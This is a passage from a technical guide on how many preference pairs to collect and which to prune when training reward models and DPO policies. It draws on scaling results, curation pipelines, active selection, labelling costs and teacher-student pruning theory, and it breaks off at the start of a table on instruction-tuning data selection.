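- σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses.
- K is the divergence budget, which caps how far the trained policy may move from the base policy. The measure is KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities.
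- p is the probability that a response from the overall pool is a possible answer to a given prompt. When p is high, comparisons made for one prompt also help with others.

The term with M comes from counting candidates. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nobody has compared any other responses, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. If rewards follow a normal distribution, each tenfold increase in candidates raises the expected best reward by less than the previous one did. The best of 10 responses is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above.

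With 10,000 comparisons and a made-up p of 0.01, log(1 + 200) is 5.3, and if K is large the limit is 3.26σ. Doubling the comparisons raises the limit by 6%, to 3.46σ. But if K is 2, the limit is 2σ with or without the extra comparisons. (For scale, choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a K of about 8.) A DPO run with a high β keeps the policy close to the reference model, so K may be what limits it, and the team should try a lower β before buying data.

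Comparing every pair of responses and ranking them all comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large. With 10,000 comparisons, a team could do this for 141 responses. The proof assumes normally distributed rewards, but the curve still fit when Aouad and colleagues examined four prompts whose gold rewards were skewed.

The same limit applies when labels have Bradley-Terry noise, but getting near it takes more comparisons. In a noisy run, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability instead of always preferring the higher gold reward. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The √(log M) curve still explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation for the two smaller proxies. Those percentages describe the curve's shape, not its height, so they don't show how many noisy comparisons equal one clean one. This kind of noise is also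 mild, because the flips are independent and concentrated near ties.

### What larger datasets have bought

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers fitted a formula to the accuracy of their reward models on held-out helpfulness labels:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere the same paper gives log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. With the natural logarithm, doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.69, or about one percentage point, and doubling the model size adds half a point. In base 10, doubling the data would add less than half a point. The fit covered only helpfulness data. On a dataset of summaries, accuracy jumped somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and the researchers found no simple formula for the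 trend.

Forum votes supply far more comparisons than annotators can. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by taking two answers to the same question and marking the one with more net votes as chosen. They then trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tracked the loss on three groups of tests.

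| Tests | Task | Effect of more pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject answers that look good but are wrong or off-topic | Loss falls steadily at every model size |
| Objective | Tell correct answers from incorrect ones, for example in mathematics and code | The 72B model improves on all tests, the 7B model on some, the 1.5B model on none |
| Subjective | Predict the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No steady improvement at any size |

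The subjective tests are closest to ordinary preference data, and Wang and colleagues trace part of the failure there to style. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of forum pairs where the chosen answer was longer, but on only 57% of those where it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. So much of what the model learned from later pairs was when not to favor the longer answer, a habit it had picked up almost at once. Learning this doesn't raise its score on a test whose judges like long answers. When Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most subjective tests, but additional pairs still did not help.

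Whether extra data seems worth having can depend on the benchmark. When the 72B reward model picked the best of 256 responses, results on AlpacaEval peaked after 0.6 million pairs, but results on Arena-Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, kept improving until about 10 million.

Cheap pairs can also reduce how many expensive ones a team needs. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72B reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, starting either from a plain language model or from the model already trained on forum votes. The table gives style-corrected accuracy in per cent.

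| Fine-tuning data | Human preferences: plain start | Human preferences: forum start | Mathematics: plain start | Mathematics: forum start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 64.8 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 65.1 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 78.2 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 68.1 | 68.9 | 79.4 | 83.0 |

After the forum stage, models trained on 7,000 pairs did better on both tests than models trained on 100,000 pairs without it. The rows don't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the three datasets also differ in who labelled them. Trained people labelled HelpSteer2, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. With 800,000 free pairs from each forum, models trained on StackExchange beat those trained on Reddit or Quora on every benchmark.

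A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is an unreliable guide to how much a policy trained with it will gain. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that judge pairs of stories by writing a verdict. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of pairs than judges that answered at once. But when the judges labelled pairs for training a policy, labels from those that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently and another language model decided which policy was better.

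Raychev and colleagues also found that enlarging the judge helped even when it was already larger than the policy, so a team could spend part of its budget on a bigger reward model instead of more pairs. Those returns are also gradual. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a reward model's pre-training validation loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the model cut the loss by about 3%.

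DPO seems to stop benefiting from more pairs sooner than reward modelling does. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports gains from as few as 1,000 pairs with large quality differences, and 5,000 such pairs roughly matched the full set of 16,500. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, found that the best number of pairs depended on the task and that training on more than that lowered performance. The models' developers tried combinations of dataset size and learning rate and kept the one that did best on development tests.

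### Scale and curation together

Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, is the largest test of whether more preference pairs help without quality control. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

The first stage of their pipeline ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Each round had four steps:

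1. People labelled a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but the final judgement was theirs.
2. Language models labelled a larger set. Their instructions included similar pairs that people had already labelled.
3. A reward model trained on the language models' labels and took a test on the human ones.
4. The pipeline looked for new pairs similar to those that the reward model found hard. It fetched up to eight for each human-labelled pair that the model ranked wrongly. For a correctly ranked pair it fetched 8(1 − p), rounded up, where p was the model's probability for the right label. A pair with p = 0.6 brought in four new ones and a pair with p = 0.9 brought in one.

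The second stage used no human labour. Pairs stayed unchanged if their existing labels matched the predictions of the best reward model from the first stage, and language models judged the rest again. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified pairs, as a second check on the original labels.

The resulting 8B model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. To find the source of the improvement, Liu and colleagues ran tests on an early version of the pool with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the small seed dataset. With curated pairs, the score kept rising, and it rose most in the second stage, which added the most data.

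This result looks quite different from Aouad and colleagues' curve. The seed dataset came from a collection of about 80,000 pairs. On their curve, going from 80,000 comparisons to 12 million would bring about two thirds as much gain as going from 600 to 300,000, even with a third of the labels flipped. The most likely explanation is the kind of noise. In the simulation, one gold model produced all the labels and the errors were independent. The public pairs came from many sources and language models had labelled much of the data, so the errors were probably shared and did not cancel.

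Liu and colleagues then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs that curation had discarded, and returned those pairs to training. This helped in every round and raised the final 8B model's score from 85.8 to 88.6. Swapping the label of a truly ambiguous pair gains nothing on average, so many of these pairs must have been mislabelled.

The human part of the pipeline mattered most. In a test limited to the first round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the reward model's score, even though several models voted several times on each pair. Human filtering added 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar pairs labelled by humans raised the score by 0.9 points over their unaided filtering.

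The quality of the human work made a large difference as well:

| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for the pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and other tools, under the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators worked on a different batch of pairs in each condition. Beforehand, models trained on the three batches had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is unlikely to be.

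### New prompts, more pairs, repeat labels or fresh responses

Adding pairs to existing prompts usually adds less information than collecting pairs on new prompts. With n responses to a prompt there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs but only n − 1 independent differences in score. UltraFeedback's four rated responses per prompt yield six pairs, or about 384,000 in all, with no new ratings, but three well-chosen differences determine the other three. Aouad and colleagues kept the number of pairs per prompt at 300 throughout, so their curve doesn't show how to divide a budget between prompts and pairs.

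A very small experiment suggests that the choice of prompts may matter more than the number of pairs, though the differences are small enough that this is only a hint. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model learned to write sonnets. DPO on 65 pairs, all on prompts the model had not yet trained on, improved its score for overlap with the original text by 0.28 points. DPO on 325 pairs from 65 prompts did not improve it.

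Labeling a pair several times and taking the majority vote makes its label more reliable. If annotators err independently on 20% of pairs, a majority of three errs on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. But the same money would pay for one label on each of three different pairs. Three independent labels are equally informative either way, and three pairs cover more kinds of difference between responses. Repeats are therefore best kept for test sets, for estimating the flip rate and for pairs whose responses were expensive to produce. They don't correct errors that all the annotators share, which may be why repeated votes from language models added so little for Liu and colleagues.

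Fresh responses from the current policy show the mistakes it makes now. In the experiments of Raychev and colleagues, the policy wrote two responses to each of 192 prompts per step, and a judge compared each pair in both orders. Over 460 steps this produced about 88,000 new pairs, before the trainer dropped those whose two verdicts cancelled out.

Training the judges on a fixed set of about 22,000 story pairs improved the policy. With a 4B judge that answered without reasoning first, the policy's rating peaked at 961 Elo points (a scale for win rates, on which higher is better) if the judge was trained and at 476 if it was not. But fresh pairs do not protect a policy from a flawed judge. With the trained 4B judge that reasoned first, the rating peaked at 803, and more pairs from that judge then lowered it to 501 by step 460.

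The quality of new responses matters too. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on that of the rejected ones. But *Olmo 3* reports no improvement from replacing the models that wrote its responses with better ones. Pairs built to preserve a quality gap between the two responses did much better.

### Choosing which pairs to label

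A team can also generate many responses and pay to label only the most useful pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes this instead of the usual practice of generating a few responses and labelling either one pair or every pair. Researchers disagree about which pairs are most useful. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties because their outcome is the hardest to predict, which agrees with the information calculation for clean labels. The paper also proves a bound on how many labels its method needs.

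The broadest recent comparison, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), found that the best pairs for DPO were nearly the opposite. Thirty language models answered each UltraFeedback prompt. A set of small reward models predicted the quality of every response, and the amount they disagreed gave the uncertainty of the prediction. A selection rule then picked one pair per prompt, a large language model labelled it, and the reward models trained on the new labels before the next batch. The researchers then trained two models on each rule's dataset, a policy with DPO and a separate reward model, both starting from the same 8B model. The table gives each one's improvement over that starting model in percentage points, and the policy's figure is an average over four benchmarks.

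| Pair selected for each prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that are both probably among the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One probably good and one probably bad response (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, selecting pairs for uncertainty was worse than selecting at random for the policy and no different for the reward model. The two rules that selected for a quality gap outperformed random selection for both. With them, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection.

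The two positions can be reconciled. Near-ties are informative for estimating a reward when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, but DPO uses each label to update the policy directly. A wide gap between the responses makes the label more reliable and gives the policy a clearly better response to move toward. Selecting for a wide gap in advance also saves the team from paying for pairs it would later prune by margin.

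The method saves labels but not computation, since 30 models had to answer every prompt. That is a good trade when people do the labelling but not when a cheap model does. When generating responses is the main expense, a team can select prompts before generating any. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues sort prompts into clusters and generate responses to a few from each. They return more often to the clusters where the policy tends to give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. They matched the accuracy of training on all the prompts with a third of the computation. Choosing prompts this way also favors mislabelled pairs, so it needs a reliable judge.

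Active selection may not outperform random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random selection with an uncertainty-based method at the same labelling budget in online DPO, where the policy writes new responses throughout training, and found random selection hard to beat. A team that tries active selection should spend part of its budget on a random sample, which it also needs to estimate the flip rate.

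### What a label costs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated in 2023 that a human label costs $0.67 and an AI label costs $0.06. At those prices, going from 80,000 comparisons to 160,000 costs $53,600 with human labels or $4,800 with AI labels. By Anthropic's formula, this adds about one percentage point of accuracy if the new labels are as good as the old ones. The next point takes another 160,000 comparisons, which cost $107,200 with human labels.

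Professional labelling can cost far more. Lambert describes a $500,000 contract, which would have to deliver about 750,000 labels to match a price of $0.67 per label.

The price of an AI label depends mostly on how much the judge reads and writes. Suppose a prompt with two responses is 1,500 tokens (word fragments), the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a provider charges hypothetical prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. One verdict then costs $0.0065. Judging each pair in both orders doubles that to $0.013, or $1,300 for 100,000 pairs. A judge that answers in one word would cost less than a quarter as much. The team must also pay to generate the responses.

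Cheap labels can be the worse buy. Suppose labelling under a strict protocol costs five times as much as quick labelling, so the same budget buys 60,000 careful labels or 300,000 quick ones. On the √(log M) curve, buying the smaller number would lose about 23% of the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. But in the test by Liu and colleagues, the full protocol gained eight times as much as quick labelling.

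## Place the dataset in the regimes that theory describes

A simple mathematical model of classification helps explain when a team should keep the pairs with the largest margins, as Deng and colleagues did, and when it should keep those with the smallest, as Qi and colleagues did. The choice depends on how many pairs there are relative to the size of the problem, how the labels go wrong, and how well the scorer ranks the pairs.

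### The teacher-student model

The model describes each preference pair by N numbers, written x, which are the differences between the two responses on N features. A dataset has P such pairs, and the features vary independently with a normal distribution. Four lists of N weights then act on x:

- The truth, w_*, gives the ranking that careful judges would settle on. The first response is better if w_*·x is positive.
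- The labeller, or teacher, has weights w_g and marks the first response as chosen if w_g·x is positive.
- The pruner has weights w_o and ranks pairs by the size of w_o·x, which is the pair's margin under the pruner's score.
- The student learns its weights from the pairs that the pruner keeps.

A score's boundary is the set of pairs on which the score is exactly zero. Papers on this model call a pair hard if it lies near the pruner's boundary and easy if it lies far away, so a hard pair is ambiguous but not necessarily difficult.

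The probability that two lists of weights disagree about a random pair is the angle between them divided by 180°, so a student whose weights are 18° from the true weights gets 10% of new pairs wrong.

### Abundant and scarce data

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) began with the case where every label is right and the pruner's weights match the labeller's. They found that the best pruning rule depends on P/N, the number of examples per dimension. When data is abundant, keeping the hard examples beats keeping a random subset of the same size. Keeping the hard examples is worse than random when data is scarce, and the better choice is to keep the easy ones.

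Hard examples become useful once the student has a rough estimate of the labeller's weights. Suppose there are two features, and the student has narrowed the direction of those weights to between 0° and 40°. Every direction in that range gives the same label to a pair that points at 20°, so that label adds no information. A pair that points at 110° is close to the boundary, and its label rules out half of the range. Without a rough estimate, the student first needs to find the general direction, which pairs with large margins show most clearly.

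Random examples also become less informative as a dataset grows, because most of them repeat what the student model has already learned. Sorscher and colleagues calculated that pruning more aggressively as the pool grows keeps the information per kept example near one nat (about 1.4 bits). The error then falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. But the pool has to keep growing too, and the calculation compares selected examples with random ones, so it doesn't justify discarding labels that a team already has.

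The switch also appeared in a real network. Sorscher and colleagues trained an image classifier on pruned subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Keeping the hard examples worked better only when the initial dataset was large.

An imperfect pruner limits how much data can usefully be removed. If its weights are 10° from the labeller's, so that it misranks 5.6% of pairs, pruning a very large dataset to less than 24% of its original size brings no further gain. At 20°, where it misranks 11.1% of pairs, the limit is 46%.

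### Labels that are wrong in a consistent way

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, let the labeller differ from the truth. Three constants, each the cosine of an angle, describe the situation:

- ρ is the alignment of the labeller with the truth.
- ρ_* is the alignment of the pruner with the truth.
- ρ_g is the alignment of the pruner with the labeller.

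A value of 1 means that the two agree on every pair. The main theorem assumes a fixed share of pairs to keep, a pruner close to perfect, and far more pairs than dimensions. Under these assumptions, keeping the hardest pairs gives the lowest error if the labeller is also close to perfect, but keeping the easiest pairs is best if the labeller is flawed.

The flawed labeller resembles a biased annotator. Suppose annotators weigh quality correctly but also give undeserved credit for length, so that their weight vector is 36° from the true one. The extra credit decides the label when the two responses are close, but rarely matters when one is clearly better. In this model the label is wrong half the time at a true margin of zero, 8% of the time at a margin of one standard deviation and 0.3% of the time at two.

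A student that trains on all these pairs copies the bias and gets 20% of new pairs wrong, however many pairs it has. With unlimited pairs and a perfect pruner, the model's formulas give an error rate on new pairs of 11.6% if the student trains on only the easiest half, 1.6% if it trains on only the easiest tenth, and about 19% if it trains on only the hardest half. If the pruner has the annotators' bias toward length, pruning changes nothing, since the student still learns the annotators' weights.

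A perfect pruner can already rank every pair, so a team that had one could correct the labels instead of discarding pairs. Dohmatob and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the student sees only which pairs the pruner keeps, but a team that prunes with a reward model has no such restriction. Keeping easy pairs therefore makes most sense when the scorer is too weak to relabel the data but doesn't share the annotators' bias.

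Dohmatob and colleagues also tested four conditions, combining little or much data with a strong or poor labeller. In each condition, they compared keeping the hardest pairs with keeping a random share.

| | Strong labeller | Poor labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | Use everything | Use everything |
| Much data | Keep a small share of hard pairs | Use everything |

The experiment did not test keeping easy pairs, which the theorem favors when data is plentiful and the labeller is poor. In that case, using all the data beat hard and random subsets, the only alternatives tested. The pruner's settings in the strong-labeller column also conflict, because they put it 60° from the labeller and 0° from the truth even though the labeller and the truth are the same there. The overall pattern is safer to use than the exact share of data that gave the lowest error.

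Dohmatob and colleagues used one model both to label ImageNet images and to prune them. Keeping easy images worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 examples, and keeping hard ones worked better at 1.2 million. More data also made the labeller and the pruner better, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the three changes caused the switch. Dohmatob and colleagues use the same theory to explain why small sets of hard problems such as LIMO and s1 can teach mathematical reasoning.

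### The hardest 2N pairs

Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, finds the best subset to keep when labels and pruner are both perfect. If P is much larger than N, that subset is only about 2N pairs from a thin band close to the boundary. The error then falls in proportion to N/P instead of √(N/P).

The result comes from a formula for a student trained with squared loss, which pulls the student's score for each pair toward +1 or −1. If the pruner keeps M pairs, the error is:

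error = (1/π) · arctan √K, where K = N/(M − N) · μ₂ν/μ₁²

Here μ₁ is the average distance of the kept pairs from the boundary, μ₂ is the average squared distance, and ν is the variance of the distance.

If N = 1,000 and P = 100,000, then without pruning M is 100,000, μ₁ is √(2/π), or 0.798, μ₂ is 1, and ν is 1 − 2/π, or 0.363. The last factor is therefore 0.571, and K is 0.571 × 1,000/99,000, or 0.0058. The square root of K is 0.076, and dividing that by π gives an error of 2.4%.

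With the best band, M is 2,000, so N/(M − N) is 1. The band is 0.025 standard deviations wide, which makes ν about 0.00005, and μ₂/μ₁² is close to 1. The square root of K is then 0.0072 and the error is 0.23%. Keeping only the 2,000 pairs nearest the boundary gives an error of 0.27%. By the same formula, a team that didn't prune would need about 11 million pairs to reach 0.23%.

The number 2N is a compromise. As M approaches N, the student has barely enough pairs to determine its weights, and N/(M − N) becomes very large. As M grows, the band has to widen and ν rises.

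However, most of the improvement over 2.4% error comes from choosing pairs at a uniform distance from the boundary, rather than from choosing ambiguous ones. Squared loss targets a score of the same size on every pair, which correct weights can produce only if all the pairs are equally far from the boundary. The variance ν measures how far the pairs depart from this condition. If the pruner kept 2,000 pairs about one standard deviation from the boundary, which are not hard at all, the band would have to be 0.041 wide and the error, by the formula, would be 0.38%.

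Reward models and DPO use a logistic loss, which doesn't require equal scores. Dohmatob links the slow rate of full-data training to losses without an exponential tail, such as squared loss. The logistic loss has an exponential tail. In the model of Sorscher and colleagues, where the student also isn't trained with squared loss, the error falls as N/P even without pruning.

### Few pairs and a good pruner

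When P is far below N, Dohmatob proves that a perfect pruner should keep the easiest 54% of the pairs. The error is then about 0.5 − 0.286·√(P/N). Without pruning, the coefficient of √(P/N) is √(2/π)/π, or about 0.254, instead of 0.286.

The difference is small. With 1,000 pairs in 100,000 dimensions, pruning lowers the error from 47.5% to 47.1%. The improvement over guessing grows with the square root of P, so the better constant has the same effect as collecting about 27% more pairs ((0.286/0.254)² ≈ 1.27). Those 270 extra labels would cost about $180 at the human price of $0.67 each, so a team with this little data should collect more.

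A less accurate pruner helps even less. Under the formula for imperfect pruners, a pruner that is 20° off gives the same benefit as collecting about 13% more pairs. The benefit disappears beyond about 31°, where the pruner misranks one pair in six. Dohmatob's simulation with a pruner 36° off is consistent with this, since using all the data gave the lowest error.

### Coin flips at the boundary

These results assume that labels near the boundary are as reliable as those elsewhere, or that they follow a consistent bias, but preference labels there are close to coin flips. In the example with 100,000 pairs, suppose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and true margins have a standard deviation of 2. Two annotators would then agree on 70% of pairs, which is close to the rates in real datasets. The 2,000 hardest pairs would all have margins below 0.05, so annotators would prefer the better response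 at most 51.3% of the time. A linear model in N dimensions can memorise random labels on up to about 2N examples, so a student could fit these 2,000 labels perfectly and still learn very little.

Dohmatob's formulas allow random labels, although the classification theorems don't use them. The table gives the resulting errors in per cent, measured against the true ranking. Every case assumes a perfect pruner.

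| Pairs kept | Certain labels: hardest | Certain labels: random | Bradley-Terry labels: hardest | Bradley-Terry labels: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 20.6 | 25.0 | 29.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 11.5 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 7.9 | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| 50,000 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| 100,000 (all) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The hardest 2,000 pairs are about nine times better than the whole dataset when the labels are certain, but six times worse with Bradley-Terry labels. Hard pairs still beat random ones at every size, so an experiment that compared only those two would make pruning look useful even though the full dataset beats both. The formulas are exact only for very large N. With 1,000 dimensions, the 25% would be even higher, because so few near-ties give little information about which response is better.

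*Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) proves a general version of this for logistic regression, which is the Bradley-Terry model when x is the difference between two responses. If the labels follow the model and P is much larger than N, no selection rule can beat the full sample, because every pair adds Fisher information. If a team can use only part of the sample, the best subset consists of pairs with uncertain outcomes whose features differ from those of the other pairs kept.

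With few pairs, Bradley-Terry noise has the opposite effect and makes pruning more valuable. By the same formulas, with P far below N, it is best to keep the easiest 40% of pairs, compared with 54% without noise. Pruning then helps as much as collecting about 65% more pairs, compared with 27% without noise. A near-tie adds as much noise to the student's weights as any other pair, but its label now carries almost no information about the right direction. The absolute gain is still small. For 1,000 pairs in 100,000 dimensions, pruning reduces the error from 48.1% to 47.5%.

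Between these extremes, training settings can determine whether pruning helps. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, study a scorer that prunes the dataset it was trained on. In one of their examples, the points form two overlapping clusters, and the odds that a point belongs to one rather than the other follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Training only on the points far from the scorer's boundary could beat training on all of them.

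This is consistent with the proof by Kolossov and colleagues, which concerns datasets with many more examples than dimensions. Cui and Lu had comparable numbers of examples and dimensions, and kept the strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights) fixed. They warn that the benefit might disappear if the regularisation were tuned. For DPO, the nearest equivalents are β, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. A team should tune these on the full dataset before crediting pruning with a gain.

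### When extra noise justifies a cut

Real labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and Kolossov and colleagues prove that in this case training on a selected subset can beat training on the full sample. For each kind of pair, their theorem compares G, the average squared gradient of the loss, with H, the curvature of the loss. G measures how much noise such pairs add to training, and H measures how strongly they constrain the weights. With a single feature, dropping a kind of pair helps if its G/H is more than twice the ratio for the whole dataset.

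For a logistic model that gives a response probability q of winning, H is proportional to q(1 − q) and G to the average squared gap between the label (1 or 0) and q. If the labels match the model, the two are equal and the ratio is 1. Three cases show what happens when they don't:

| Kind of pair | G | H | G/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie, any flip rate | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.0 |
| Model predicts 85%, annotators flip a coin | 0.373 | 0.128 | 2.9 |
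| Margin of 4, with 5% of labels flipped | 0.064 | 0.018 | 3.6 |

If the dataset's overall ratio is near 1, the exact ties should stay. The model already gives each response in a tie a 50% chance of being preferred, so random label flips do no extra harm there. The pairs to drop are those whose labels are much noisier than the model predicts. These include pairs with a real difference too small for annotators to see, and clear pairs that were labeled carelessly. This is only a rough guide, because dropping pairs also changes the model's predictions for the rest.

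A scorer that uses the labels can target such pairs directly. In another example, Cui and Lu flipped 20% of the labels at random, trained a classifier on the whole dataset and discarded every example it got wrong. Retraining on the rest, with the regularisation again fixed, lowered the error. This rule removes mostly clear mistakes, whereas a cut by margin size removes ties whether or not their labels are right.

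The distinction also affects Sorscher and colleagues' rule. Their practical score multiplies the scorer's output by the label, so a clear example with a wrong label gets a large negative margin and counts as one of the hardest. This rarely matters with perfect labels and a good scorer. In a preference dataset with many wrong labels, keeping the hardest pairs by that score would select the mislabeled ones.

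### How good the scorer has to be

A team can estimate its scorer's angle from held-out labels, after allowing for label noise. Let e be the flip rate and a the share of labels with which the scorer agrees. If the scorer's mistakes are independent of the annotators', the share of pairs that it misranks is:

s = (1 − e − a) / (1 − 2e)

If a reward model agrees with 75% of labels and 16% of the labels are flipped, s = 0.09/0.68, or about 13%, which corresponds to an angle of 24°. According to Sorscher and colleagues' calculation, pruning a large dataset to less than roughly half its size would then bring no further benefit, even with perfect labels. If the reward model has learned the annotators' biases, its agreement with the labels will overstate its accuracy, and the estimated angle will be too small.

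Kolossov and colleagues recommend allowing for the scorer's uncertainty when selecting pairs. The less a team trusts its scorer, the closer its selection should be to random. In a simple case with separate groups of examples, the best number to take from each group is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the true probability of the less likely label. Suppose the scorer estimates q at 2% in one group and 40% in another. A team that trusts these estimates should take 3.5 times as many examples from the second group. If either probability could be ten points higher, the safest choice is to plan for 12% and 50%, which lowers the ratio to 1.5.

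A weak scorer can still be good enough to choose training data. Kolossov and colleagues selected images from a pool of 34,345, using scorers trained on either 14,720 or 1,472 other images, and trained a classifier on features from the selected images. The classifier's error was about the same with either scorer. It stayed close to the full-data error when they kept as little as 40% of the images, and was sometimes lower. But object labels are more reliable than preferences, so the experiment tests an imperfect scorer but not noisy near-ties.

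Training the scorer also uses up labels. In Cui and Lu's theory, a team has a fixed number of labels and must use some of them to train the scorer. If the budget is small and a perfect scorer is available without using any labels, keeping easy examples is best. If the scorer must be trained from the same budget, keeping easy examples is consistently worse than keeping hard ones. The examples that a poor scorer rates as easy mostly reflect its own predictions, and training on them pushes the final model toward the scorer's errors. Scorers trained on about as many examples as there are dimensions do especially badly because they overfit. Using an existing public reward model saves these labels, but its training data may share the annotators' biases.

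### Finding P/N for a preference dataset

P is the number of pairs, but N is harder to determine. If a team trains only the last layer of a reward model with 4,096 internal features, N is 4,096. A dataset of 60,000 pairs then has about 15 pairs per dimension, which is fairly abundant, while a pilot set of 2,000 has about half a pair. Full fine-tuning changes billions of parameters, but most do not act as separate dimensions, because the model starts with useful features. Sorscher and colleagues found that a pre-trained image model fine-tuned on a selected tenth of CIFAR-10 could match one fine-tuned on all of it.

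The results of Gao and colleagues also suggest that N is not the parameter count. If it were, a larger model would have less data per dimension and should need easier pairs, but their larger models could use more of the hard pairs. A larger model probably starts with better features, so it has less to learn from the pairs.

A team can estimate an effective N by assigning random labels to subsets of different sizes and training on each with its usual settings. A linear model can fit random labels on up to about 2N examples. If training accuracy stays near 100% for 3,000 random labels but falls for larger subsets, the effective N is about 1,500, and a dataset of 60,000 pairs has 40 pairs per dimension. The estimate is crude for a deep network, but it shows whether a run could memorise its whole dataset. If it could, near-ties are likely to do harm, and the team should tune the regularisation,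 collect more pairs or keep only the easier ones. If it could not, the theory gives no reason to remove pairs just because they are ambiguous, but it does support removing pairs whose labels are biased or noisier than the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

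## Compare with what instruction tuning has shown

Developers usually train a language model on example answers before they train it on preference pairs. This earlier stage is called instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning. Each example is a prompt x with one answer y, and training minimises:

L = −Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is one token of the answer, y_<t is the part of the answer before it, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The loss falls as the model gives the example answer a higher probability. Researchers have tried pruning pools of millions of examples at this stage, far more than most preference datasets hold.

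### Small sets that won

Three projects from 2023 provided evidence for training on small datasets. *LIMA* trained a model on 1,000 handpicked examples. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people preferred such a model to ones trained on noisier datasets ten times larger. *AlpaGasus* had ChatGPT rate the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written answers, and kept about 9,000 with high ratings. The resulting model beat one trained on all 52,000. DEITA scored examples for complexity and quality and skipped any too similar to those already chosen. With about 6,000 examples, it matched models trained on more than ten times as many.

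The usual explanation is that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, and instruction tuning only teaches it how to present an answer. A thousand good examples may be enough for that, while thousands of mediocre ones teach a worse style. But *LIMA* compared data from different sources, not a full dataset with its best examples. Many later tests selected about 10,000 examples from pools of 100,000 to 200,000, while developers of widely used models train on hundreds of thousands or millions.

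### Selecting from millions of examples

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six selection methods on two large pools. OpenHermes has over a million examples from 16 sources, and WildChat supplied about 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each method chose 10,000 examples, and they also drew five random sets of the same size. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent.

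| Pool and model | Before tuning | Five random sets | Six selected sets | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
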